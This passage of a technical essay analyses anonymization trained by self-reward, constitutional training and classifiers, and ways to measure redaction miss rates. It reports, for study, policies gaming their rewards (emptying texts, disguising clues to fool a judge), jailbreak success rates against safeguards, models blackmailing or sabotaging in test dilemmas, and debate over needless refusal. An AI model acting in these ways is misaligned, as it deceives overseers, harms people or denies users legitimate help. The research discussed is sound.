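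Let $n$ be the number of attributes to hide, $g$ the number that the attacker guesses confidently, and $\bar c$ its average confidence in those guesses, or 0 if there are none. The privacy reward is

$$r_{\text{privacy}}=0.7\left(1-\frac{g}{n}\right)+0.3\,(1-\bar c).$$

The utility grade $r_{\text{utility}}$ is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented information. The full reward is

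$$R=\begin{cases}0.9\,r_{\text{privacy}}+0.1\,r_{\text{utility}} & \text{if } r_{\text{utility}}\ge 0.55 \text{ and the length is acceptable,}\\-1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An acceptable length is between half and twice the number of words in the input.

The reward gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and utility a weight of only 0.1. With eight attributes to hide, each additional one hidden adds about 0.08 to the reward if the average confidence stays the same. Lowering the utility grade from a perfect 1 to the minimum of 0.55 reduces the reward by only 0.045. The policy therefore gains by hiding one more attribute even if that lowers utility to the minimum.

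Hiding the last exposed attribute raises the privacy reward the most. If the attacker is 90% confident in each guess, going from two exposed attributes to one adds 0.09 to it, while going from one to none adds 0.36, because the confidence term then reaches its maximum. This suits a task in which a single leak can do harm.

Averaging confidence is less helpful because it can reduce the reward for hiding an attribute. Suppose the attacker guesses one attribute with 90% confidence and another with 60%. If the policy hides the second, the average rises from 75% to 90%, which cancels about half the reward for hiding it.

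### Results under outside attackers

The researchers tested GRASP on SEAL's two evaluation sets. The main set has 723 comments from the 25 held-out profiles. The hard set has 500 texts that Kim and colleagues had a model write about the same people, with clues spread through the story instead of stated outright. GLM-5, a more capable model that took no part in the training, attacked the anonymized texts and graded their usefulness.

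| Method | Main set: attributes inferred | Main set: meaning kept | Hard set: attributes inferred | Hard set: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial anonymization with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| SEAL, two rounds | 26.2% | 0.60 | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| GRASP, two rounds | 26.0% | 0.61 | 43.0% | 0.60 |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4% | 0.47 | 36.9% | 0.45 |
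| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

Self-reward improved on imitation. In a separate comparison on the hard set, after three rounds, the imitation-trained model left 56.4% of attributes inferable and GRASP left 37.7%.

GRASP's gain over SEAL is much smaller. The two are almost level after two rounds, and GRASP pulls ahead mainly because it keeps removing information in later rounds, after SEAL has stopped improving. Still, it is encouraging that a small model's own grades could replace GPT-4o's preferences without making the anonymizer worse.

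The loss of meaning is severe. For example, the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" suggests a low income. GRASP turns it into "Housing costs are a significant expense" after three rounds and "It can be expensive to find a place to live" after five. The final version reads well and protects the author, but only by removing all information about them. That may be acceptable for a casual post, but a clinic's phone log rewritten this way would be useless.

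The best round to stop at depends on how bad a leak is compared with a lost detail. The paper ranks rounds by the relative drop in inference accuracy minus the relative loss of utility, so a 10% drop in accuracy offsets a 10% loss of utility. By that measure, GRASP is best after two rounds. Someone who considers leaks far worse would choose a later round.

### Income and place of birth

On the main set, privacy hardly improved for income and got worse for place of birth. GLM-5 correctly inferred 53.6% of incomes at GRASP's most private round, compared with 56.1% from the unchanged text. Its accuracy for place of birth rose from 32.1% to 50.0%.

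The paper doesn't give the number of cases for each attribute, but the percentages allow an estimate. GRASP's income scores of 53.6% and 60.7% in different rounds match 15 and 17 out of 28. Its birthplace scores are all multiples of one eighth, so the 50% is probably four cases out of eight. Eight cases are far too few to show that anonymization made birthplaces easier to infer. On the hard set, accuracy for birthplace fell from 90.8% to 12.0%.

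The same estimate raises doubts about the whole main-set comparison. The scores for the unchanged text fit 98 income cases and 28 birthplace cases, over three times as many as GRASP's scores fit. This suggests that the researchers evaluated GRASP on only part of the main set. GRASP's inference accuracy after one round also differs between the ablation results (37.8%) and the main results (31.9%), which supports the same conclusion. On the hard set, the corresponding figures agree to within a percentage point, so the fall from 78.1% to 33.2% is the more reliable result.

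Income is harder to hide, and no method lowered the attacker's accuracy much. On the hard set, GRASP only reduced it from 52.0% to 45.7%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing the most common answer. The attack prompt that Kim and colleagues published lets the attacker decline to guess most attributes when unsure, but requires it to pick an income bracket. An attacker that always picks "medium" will often be right without any clue in the text.

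Staab and colleagues noticed a similar effect with a comment about shades of lipstick. The anonymizer had removed every mention of the writer's sex, but the attacker still guessed it correctly from the topic. Inference accuracy therefore includes some lucky guesses, and we shouldn't expect it to reach zero.

### What each part of the reward does

The GRASP researchers retrained the model, changing one part at a time. The next table compares the versions after three rounds on the hard set. Utility is the average of readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented information.

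| Version | Attributes inferred | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.4% | 0.92 |
| Full GRASP | 37.7% | 0.77 |
| No confidence term | 77.3% | 1.00 |
| Penalty only for correct guesses | 39.5% | 0.78 |
| No utility floor | 31.3% | 0.68 |
| No attacker feedback when rewriting | 35.6% | 0.72 |
| 2,000 training prompts instead of 5,000 | 38.2% | 0.79 |
| Four rewrites per group instead of eight | 50.6% | 0.89 |

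Without the confidence term, training undid the protection that the model had learned by imitation, and the attacker inferred nearly as much as from the unchanged text. The paper explains that counting exposed attributes is too coarse, so many rewrites in a group tie on privacy. Presumably, only the small utility term then separates them, and GRPO's standardization magnifies it to full strength. The highest-scoring rewrite is then the one that changes the text least. The utility score of almost 1 fits this explanation, since the model was practically copying its input.

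A graded signal of this kind would help less in redaction, because a redactor either masks a span or doesn't, while a rewriting model can make a clue gradually vaguer. If all eight versions leave a patient number visible, a judge's probability that the number is sensitive can't distinguish between them.

GRASP penalizes any confident guess, right or wrong. The researchers also tried penalizing only correct guesses, as AgentStealth does, and report that the policy then learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. It reworded clues just enough for the frozen copy to guess wrong, but a stronger attacker could still recover the truth. The policy in Zhou's mathematics experiment similarly learned to produce errors that its judge accepted.

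The measured difference is small, however. The paper compares 43.0% for this version with 37.7% for full GRASP, but it takes each version at the round with its best trade-off, which was the second for this version and the third for full GRASP. After two rounds, this version is at 43.0% and full GRASP at 43.6%. After three, they are at 39.5% and 37.7%. The argument for penalizing every confident guess makes sense, but these numbers provide little evidence for it.

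Without a length limit, the policy learned to produce nearly empty texts, which leak nothing. Requiring it to keep at least half of the words prevented this.

Removing the utility floor improved privacy but reduced utility considerably, so the floor does restrain the policy. But it protects meaning only indirectly, because it applies to the average of three scores. A readable rewrite that invents nothing gets full marks on two of them, so it averages 0.67 and passes the floor of 0.55 even if it keeps none of the original meaning.

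Both guards also apply to a single round of rewriting during training. In use, the model rewrites its own output up to five times, and each round can lose more of the text's meaning. On the hard set, the meaning score fell from 0.76 after the first round to 0.36 after the fifth.

The remaining versions mostly shift the balance between privacy and utility. Without attacker feedback, for example, the model removed slightly more information but lost more meaning. With groups of four rewrites instead of eight, the model stayed much closer to its starting point, perhaps because smaller groups tie more often.

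### When the attacker sees leaks that aren't there

Penalizing every confident guess can make an anonymizer remove harmless details, because some of those guesses have no basis in the text. These removals are the equivalent of false alarms.

Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call such guesses "ghost leaks". They tested SEAL on 885 real Reddit posts that disclosed health conditions. An attacker's success rate fell from 49.4% to 2.3%, but utility fell to 0.63. On synthetic conversations, the success rate fell from 44.4% to 17.9% and utility to 0.46. Duan and colleagues think SEAL learned from its teacher to keep editing but not when to stop. A model can achieve a low leak rate on almost any text by removing most of the content, which makes the result on real posts less impressive.

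Their remedy is an arbitrator, a model that checks whether the text supports each guess before the anonymizer acts on it. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in every role, the arbitrator lowered the attacker's success on the real posts from 15.9% to 11.4% and raised utility from 0.82 to 0.86. On the synthetic conversations, utility rose from 0.73 to 0.88, but the attacker's success also rose, from 19.5% to 21.3%.

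The arbitrator can also dismiss a real leak. Three people checked a sample of its decisions, and the reported rates suggest that it dismissed one of 22 genuine leaks with Llama and three of 21 with Qwen2.5-7B. Among the guesses it considered entirely invalid, 3.3% were genuine leaks, probably one in 30 for each model. If that rate is accurate, the anonymizer should act on those guesses too at a cost ratio of 100, because the decision threshold is then 0.99%.

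Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026) use a simpler check in *GuardianAgent*. Their system responds to a guess with heavier rewriting only if the guess appears in the original text or shares a word with it. This prevents needless edits when the attacker makes something up, but it would also dismiss "Glendale" as a guess about the left shark comment, because the word isn't there. They acknowledge that the check can't recognize correct inferences like this one, so the system starts with stronger rewriting when the risk is high.

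### Average accuracy is not a miss rate

GRASP shows that a small model can become a better anonymizer by learning from its own attacks. The model was trained under favorable conditions, with a frozen judge, training data from GPT-4o, and safeguards the researchers designed to address failures they saw during training. The people in both test sets were also invented.

The measured leak rate depends on the attacker. After five rounds on the hard set, GLM-5 inferred 33.2% of the attributes from GRASP's rewrites, Qwen3 29.3% and GPT-OSS 23.0%. An attacker with other sources of information could do better. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested web-searching agents on the profiles of 338 Hacker News users after a model had removed direct identifiers. The agents correctly named 226 of them, although these users had publicly linked their real identities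 and were probably easier to find than most.

An average over attributes is also a poor measure of how many people remain exposed. Suppose a text contains clues to four attributes, and an attacker has a 33.2% chance of inferring each. If the four inferences are independent, the attacker gets at least one right in 80% of such texts. The reward has the same weakness because it treats all attributes as equally harmful to reveal, although a person's place of birth may matter far less than their income, or far more.

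The task is easier than redaction in one respect. The attacker's prompt names each attribute on a fixed list, so the attacker doesn't have to decide what is sensitive. A clinic could copy this by having the attacker look for patient numbers, birth dates and phone numbers in every redacted log. That would help a model that can recognize a patient number but wouldn't flag one unprompted. It wouldn't help with kinds of information missing from the list, and according to the GRASP paper, covering health status or political views would require new data and retraining.

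The paper reports only how much GLM-5 inferred in total. That total combines leaks that the frozen copy missed, which earned reward during training, with leaks that it noticed but the policy failed to remove. The most useful figure for judging the self-reward would be how often GLM-5 inferred an attribute that the frozen copy had failed to guess, because it would show how large a blind spot the policy and its attacker share.

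## Constitutional training and the balance between missed harm and needless refusal

The attacker in *GRASP* looks only for attributes on a fixed list. A developer can also write broader principles and have a judge grade outputs against them. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 to train a chat assistant, and called the list of principles a constitution. A chat assistant's errors are also not equally serious. Helping with a dangerous request corresponds to a miss in redaction, and refusing a harmless one corresponds to a false alarm.

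### Critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that human feedback had taught to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers:

1. The researchers gave it a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. They had 182,831 of these prompts. People had written 23% of them and a model had written the rest.
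2. The model answered, often by helping.
3. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random and asked the model to criticize its answer by that standard.
4. They asked it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. The model went through steps 3 and 4 four times for each prompt.
5. They trained a fresh model, which had so far only learned to predict text, on all the rewrites and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

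The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models' rewrites were nearly as harmless without them.

Later rewrites could remove useful information. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first rewrite calls stealing illegal and suggests assistance programs and food banks instead. The fourth criticism is that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, although the prompt doesn't mention children, and the fourth rewrite no longer says that stealing is illegal. When Bai and colleagues scored the rewrites with models trained on human preferences, harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell with each round. Similarly, *GRASP*'s anonymizer lost more meaning each time it rewrote a text.

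Drawing principles at random works for general advice about avoiding harm, but not for specific rules. With 16 principles and four draws, each principle has only a 23% chance of being applied to a given prompt. A clinic with a rule about patient numbers would want the judge to apply it to every document.

### From written principles to a reward

The second stage replaces human judgments about harm with a model's judgments:

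1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Another language model, the *feedback model*, sees the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and both answers, labeled A and B. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label, for example 70% for A.
3. The researchers combine these 182,831 labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and use them to train a *preference model*, which gives any single answer a score.
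4. Reinforcement learning trains the model from the first stage to produce answers with higher scores.

Crowdworkers tested the models by talking to them and choosing between pairs of answers, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They found the constitutional model significantly more harmless than the models trained only on human labels, and it was also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Letting the feedback model reason before choosing made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. After the first stage alone, the model was still more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

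The comparison somewhat favors the constitutional model. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the request over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. But the human labels used to train the rival model came from an earlier period, when workers picked the more harmless answer and so probably rewarded evasion. The comparison therefore penalized the rival for refusals that its training had not discouraged. On a separate harmfulness score, where evasive answers should do well, both models improved during training.

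### Overconfident labels and formulaic answers

When the feedback model chose immediately, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0% or 100%. When it reasoned first, it usually named the winner in its reasoning before giving its choice, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues found that limiting these probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. Without a limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

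The arithmetic of preference models shows how strong this limit is. If a label gives answer A a probability $q$ of being better, a standard preference model learns scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ such that

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A label of 99% produces a difference of 4.6, and a label of 60% produces a difference of 0.41. The limit therefore shrinks the effect of a confident label by a factor of 11, whether the label is right or wrong. In redaction, it would also hide how serious an error is, because a redaction that exposes a minor's name and one that needlessly covers a weekday would both lose to a perfect redaction by 60 to 40.

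The limit didn't prevent reward hacking. With too much training, the models became overly harsh toward users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. When one model was asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly rejected the idea and then reassured the user at length. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The answers seemed to improve, but the researchers judged this by reading examples, not by measuring it.

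### How constitutional training differs from self-reward

Constitutional AI relies on people more than its common description as a model supervising itself suggests. People write the principles, so the standard doesn't come from the policy's own habits, as it does in majority voting. Human labels still teach helpfulness, which keeps the policy from earning a high score by refusing everything. They help prevent needless refusal, but preventing harmful help, the more serious error, depends on the feedback model's labels.

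Those labels are also fixed before reinforcement learning starts, which rules out the kind of decline that Zhu and colleagues saw when the judge changed along with the policy. But the preference model was trained on answers from the first-stage model, so it has to score increasingly unfamiliar answers as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues propose updating the preference model with new AI labels during training. That would keep its training data relevant, but would also make the method more like a self-rewarding loop.

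The feedback model is separate from the policy but comes from the same series of models, so it may well share the policy's blind spots. The researchers tested how well such models judge on 438 pairs of answers. They wrote roughly half of the pairs for this test because models already chose correctly in well over 90% of the older, easier ones. The results provide little evidence about rare misses, since every pair contains a worse answer for the judge to find.

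### Classifiers trained from a constitution

Developers can also use a constitution to generate training data for a separate model that checks inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such checkers to keep Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Their constitution lists restricted topics and explicitly permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model wrote requests on these topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Translation and paraphrasing made the examples more varied. The researchers trained the classifiers on these examples and on ordinary harmless text.

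Labelling each text by what the model was told to write avoids some of the problems with a self-judge, which has to work out whether a finished text is harmful. The output classifier estimates the probability of harm after each token and stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. The developer can therefore change the balance between missed harm and needless refusal by moving the threshold, without retraining, as Elkan recommended.

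In January 2026 the company described a successor in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The figures for both systems are:

| | No classifiers | First system | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attacks that got past the safeguards | 86% | 4.4% | – |
| Added refusals | – | 0.38% of traffic | 0.05% of harmless queries |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% | about 1% |

For the successor, Anthropic instead reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by human testers. That result can't be compared with the 4.4%, which counts every successful attack in an automated test. The first system's human testing also needs careful interpretation, because testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype that refused far more often than the version with the 0.38% figure. Sharma and colleagues tested that version automatically.

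Much of the successor's saving in compute comes from checking conversations in two steps. The first check uses little compute and runs on every conversation. Only the conversations it flags go to a second check, which is more accurate but uses more compute. A false alarm in the first check uses a little extra compute instead of causing a refusal, so the first check's threshold can be low. A clinic could copy this by having a small model mark every span with even a slight chance of being sensitive, and a larger model decide which marks to keep. But the larger model would review only the marked spans, so the system's recall couldn't exceed the small model's.

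### What a needless refusal costs

Developers disagree about how bad a refusal is. Some treat refusal as the safe default, because declining to answer doesn't help anyone do harm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that evasion can be a virtue in some contexts, and the crowdworkers in their earlier research rewarded it. The prototype classifiers were designed on the same reasoning, with robustness as the priority even if that meant many refusals.

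The other view counts refusals as a harm. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that always says "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable one. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls Anthropic's first classifiers too strict because they wrongly flagged about 1 in 260 legitimate queries. Anthropic's own paper on the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), similarly reports that the first system's refusals and computing costs limited its use in practice.

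Part of this disagreement is about how often dangerous requests occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and the rates in the table apply to real traffic. For every million requests, the first system prevents 0.816 harmful answers on average and adds 3,800 refusals. Ignoring computing costs, it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 4,700 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the successor prevents the same number with 500 refusals, the break-even ratio falls to about 610. Many people would accept either ratio for chemical weapons, but both are far too high for rude jokes. A single policy on refusals can therefore be too lax about one subject and too strict about another.

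These error rates would be a poor fit for redaction, where cases that do serious harm if missed are much more common. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 spans are sensitive. Missing 4.4% of them leaves 44 exposed. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, those 44 misses are as bad as 4,400 false alarms, while wrongly removing 0.38% of the harmless spans produces only 72. A clinic with such a redactor should lower its removal threshold and accept many more needless removals.

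Chat assistant developers and redactors also receive different complaints. A user whose harmless question is refused notices immediately and can rephrase it or switch to a competitor, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce refusals. Needless redactions are harder to notice, as the Epstein files showed, so redactors face pressure mainly from people whose information they exposed. Developers used to chat assistants may therefore set the cost ratio too low for redaction, while a redaction office that relies on complaints may set it too high.

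Bai and colleagues also made each refusal less harmful by training the assistant to explain its objections. A redactor could do something similar by labeling each bar with the kind of information it covers. A reader who sees "patient number" over what is obviously a form number could then object, which makes false alarms easier to correct. If each false alarm does less harm, a miss is worse relative to a false alarm, so the redactor can mask more freely.

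### What carries over to new situations

Anthropic's constitution has grown considerably since 2022. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the current version, a 20,000-word document that the company uses in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Whether a model applies such a document beyond its training examples seems to depend on what those examples contain.

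In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three tests.

| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
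| Good behavior in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Every example in the second row shows the model behaving well in a situation very close to the test, yet the effect is small. Examples that also explain the behavior worked far better. The advice data is least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice in an ordinary chat, but training on it matched the results of the larger set with 1/28 of the data. It also led to better results on a broader audit. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in held-out audits.

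The last row is a modern counterpart to Bai and colleagues' first stage. Claude produced the advice data by drafting an answer, rereading it with the relevant section of the constitution, and rewriting it to fit. Skipping the rewrite lost nearly all the benefit. In a different experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

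When Kutasov and colleagues used their existing preference model to select good examples, the result was worse than the 15% they got with a prompted judge. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated in this unfamiliar setting. They also tried many versions of the data while checking results on these same tests, so their best figures may be somewhat too favorable, although the broader audit supports them. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward when training encourages this.

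Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they first read documents about different specifications. Examples alone can fit more than one rule. If a redactor is trained on a hundred logs with a masked five-digit patient number, it could learn to mask five-digit numbers or to mask whatever leads to a patient's record. Both rules fit those logs, but only the second would mask patient identifiers at a clinic that uses letters instead.

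Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned from long-term research toward more immediate safety problems.

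*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are compatible with Lindsey's assessment, because the agents worked on failures that researchers could already measure and could discard whatever didn't help. Developers can improve generalization when they have a test for it, but they have no such test for a kind of sensitive item that nobody has identified.

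### What written principles could add to redaction

None of these studies trained a redactor, but a short constitution for the clinic's phone logs might contain these rules:

- Mask anything that identifies a patient, including names, birth dates, phone numbers and patient numbers.
- Leave in weekdays, department names and the numbers of blank forms.
- Treat one missed item as being as bad as 100 needless removals.

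The first rule helps a judge that can recognize a patient number but wouldn't otherwise treat it as sensitive. The second is included because Sharma and colleagues found that naming permitted content is essential for limiting needless refusals. A model could also use both rules to write artificial logs with the named items in known places, which would provide correct labels without anyone reading a real patient's file. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that reasons carry over better than bare examples, so it may be worth including the reason for each decision, for example that a patient number leads to a medical record.

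The third rule is harder to put into practice, because a preference label normally doesn't include costs. Suppose the feedback model compares two redactions that differ only in whether they mask one number, and gives that number a 2% chance of being sensitive. If that becomes the label, it favors leaving the number in by 98 to 2. To include the cost ratio $R$, the developer could change the label for the masked version to

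$$\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the item is sensitive. This exceeds 50% exactly when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+R)$, the usual decision threshold.

| Judge's probability that the item is sensitive | Label for masking at a ratio of 100 | After limiting to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 40% |

The adjustment corrects the label for the doubtful item in the first row. In the last row, the judge fails to recognize the item, and the label still favors the leak. Limiting the labels weakens that preference but doesn't reverse it. Limiting them also treats the second and third rows alike, although the second item is 50 times as likely to be sensitive as the third.

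Comparing pairs might help a judge notice some items, because a number stands out when it is masked in one version and visible in the other. Comparison doesn't help in this way when the number is visible in both.

Broad wording doesn't solve this either. "Anything that identifies a patient" covers a bed number in the phone log, because anyone with that day's ward list can look up who was in the bed. But the judge sees only the log, where the bed number looks as harmless as "Form 12". Anthropic concedes in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations, and says it tries to cultivate good judgment instead. Even with good judgment, the judge would still lack the ward list. The clinic can add bed numbers to its rules, but only after someone realizes they identify patients.

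## Measuring and limiting misses with human-checked samples

A nurse who read fifty of the clinic's original phone logs would probably notice the bed numbers that the redactor and its judge both treat as harmless. The clinic can therefore use labels from people outside the training loop to measure misses that self-grading can't detect. These labels are scarce, so the clinic has to decide how many to collect and what to use them for.

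### How well current redactors perform

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It labels each token of a text as harmless or as one of eight kinds of private information. Its recall is close to 98% on one benchmark and far lower on others:

| Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k (synthetic, six languages) | 98.0% | 94.0% |
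| CredData (passwords and keys in code) | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| SPY (synthetic medical and legal questions) | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| Nemotron (synthetic personal data) | 70.4% | 46.4% |
| Gretel (financial documents in English) | 49.0% | 63.8% |

The first three rows come from *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), who counted tokens. The last two come from *OpenAI Privacy Filter* by Uppala (2026), an independent test on 32 datasets. Uppala counted an item as found only if the model marked its exact boundaries, so some of those misses are names or addresses that the model mostly covered.

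On Brynjólfsson and colleagues' hand-labeled documents, Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, while large general-purpose models with file-editing tools averaged 0.71. On the part of the benchmark that people also redacted, those models scored 0.81 and the pooled human decisions scored 0.77. The score penalizes needless masking as well as misses, so it isn't recall. With ten items that must be masked, missing one gives 0.90, and masking all ten plus part of a harmless passage gives 0.91. If the needless mask fills the whole gap between two items, the score drops to 0.83. The benchmark therefore treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, so a clinic that considers a miss 100 times as bad shouldn't choose a redactor by this score.

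*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested whether a reader could still infer confidential facts after redaction. It used 514 real texts, mostly corporate and government emails, and divided their content into 8,053 facts. GPT-5-mini had the best privacy result, removing 80.9% of the sensitive facts but keeping only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Masking keywords removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model.

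Jeon and colleagues measured the errors of GPT-4.1-mini, the evaluator that classified which facts a reader could still infer from a redacted text. It missed 1.45% of the facts in the original texts. When they removed the supporting evidence, it still marked 2.62% of the facts as inferable. A perfect redactor would therefore appear to leak about 2.6% of facts, so this evaluator can't confirm a miss rate of 0.1%. The first kind of error hides leaks, and its rate is probably higher than 1.45% on redacted texts, which often contain only a partial hint instead of the full statement.

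### Why scores fall on unfamiliar text

Some of the drop comes from different definitions of "sensitive". SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's name counts as a false alarm. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) scored one detector on the same examples with two sets of labels. The detector's recall on driver's license numbers was 59.8% with the benchmark's original labels and 94.9% with the study's own.

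Recall also depends on the wording around an item. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter caught 91.9% of phone numbers when the sentence first said what the number was, 57.4% when the explanation came afterwards, and 31.8% when there was no explanation. It caught 67.4% when the digits were spelled out as words. A model trained on tidy examples can learn to rely on cues that a receptionist in a hurry leaves out.

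Even a redactor trained for one kind of document has trouble with unusual items. In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, a customized system missed 116 of 15,201 identifiers. Nine of the missed identifiers were names, all of which were also ordinary words, such as "Guy" and "Strong".

Commercial tools for detecting sensitive information vary widely even on an item as well defined as a Social Security number. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four of the most common detectors on 1,773 annotated documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's 70%. The researchers annotated the documents by hand because all four tools failed to detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information they had recorded.

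### From missed items to exposed documents

A redactor with 99% recall can still expose a patient, because one miss can be enough. If a document contains $k$ sensitive items and the redactor catches each independently with probability $r$, the chance of at least one miss is $1-r^k$.

| Recall | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

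To keep the risk below 1% for documents with 20 items, the redactor needs a recall of 99.95%.

Real misses tend to cluster, because a redactor that misses a name once may miss it every time. The same number of misses then affects fewer documents than if they were independent. Even so, *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* (Ji, Shen and colleagues) cites a study in which a 5% miss rate left an identifier in 94.2% of documents. If misses were independent, each document would need about 56 identifiers to produce that figure.

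Some misses don't identify anyone. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, the redactor left part of a name in 13 of the 71 reports that contained names, or 18%. Experts judged that one leak identified a person directly, two did so indirectly, and the other ten, such as stray initials, wouldn't allow identification. Dividing the 13 leaks by all 5,042 reports in the test set would give a leak rate of 0.26%, which is misleading in the same way as the Justice Department's share of pages.

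### How many items to check

Suppose a reviewer checks $n$ randomly chosen sensitive items and finds that the redactor masked all of them. If the true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a miss rate below 0.1%, the clinic therefore has to check about 3,000 sensitive items without finding a miss. At 20 items per log, that means 150 logs. Each miss raises the requirement:

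| Misses found | 95% upper bound | Items needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The clinic should choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding logs until the bound looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes independent items. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested several redactors on 100 synthetic résumés with 900 personal details. The three that used a name-recognition model caught all 900. If the details were independent, this would support a miss rate below 0.33%, but the 100 job references in those résumés shared only five different names. As evidence about unfamiliar names, they are closer to five items than to 100, and catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

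For the same reason, an overall bound is a poor guide to the miss rate for rare kinds of item. If the 3,000 items include ten bed numbers and the redactor masked all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of bed numbers. The clinic would have to find more logs with bed numbers to get a more precise estimate.

Reviewers also overlook errors. If they notice only a share $h$ of the redactor's misses, the bound after a clean check is $3/(hn)$. At $h = 50\%$, the clinic needs 6,000 items instead of 3,000. Reviewer error also matters in *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, where two auditors found no remaining identifiers in 400 redacted Japanese medical narratives. If the sample were random and the auditors perfect, the upper bound on the share of such narratives still containing an identifier would be 0.75%. The study does not claim this bound,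 and it notes that identifiers could remain outside the sample.

### Why reviewers have to search the original text

As in the HHS pilot, reviewers who check only what the model flagged won't find its misses. Suppose a batch of logs has 20,000 spans, of which 1,000 are sensitive, and the redactor misses ten. Those ten are among the roughly 19,000 spans it didn't flag, so a reviewer would read about 1,900 unflagged spans for each miss found. Reading complete originals is a straightforward way to find misses, and it gives the reviewer the context needed to recognize a sensitive item.

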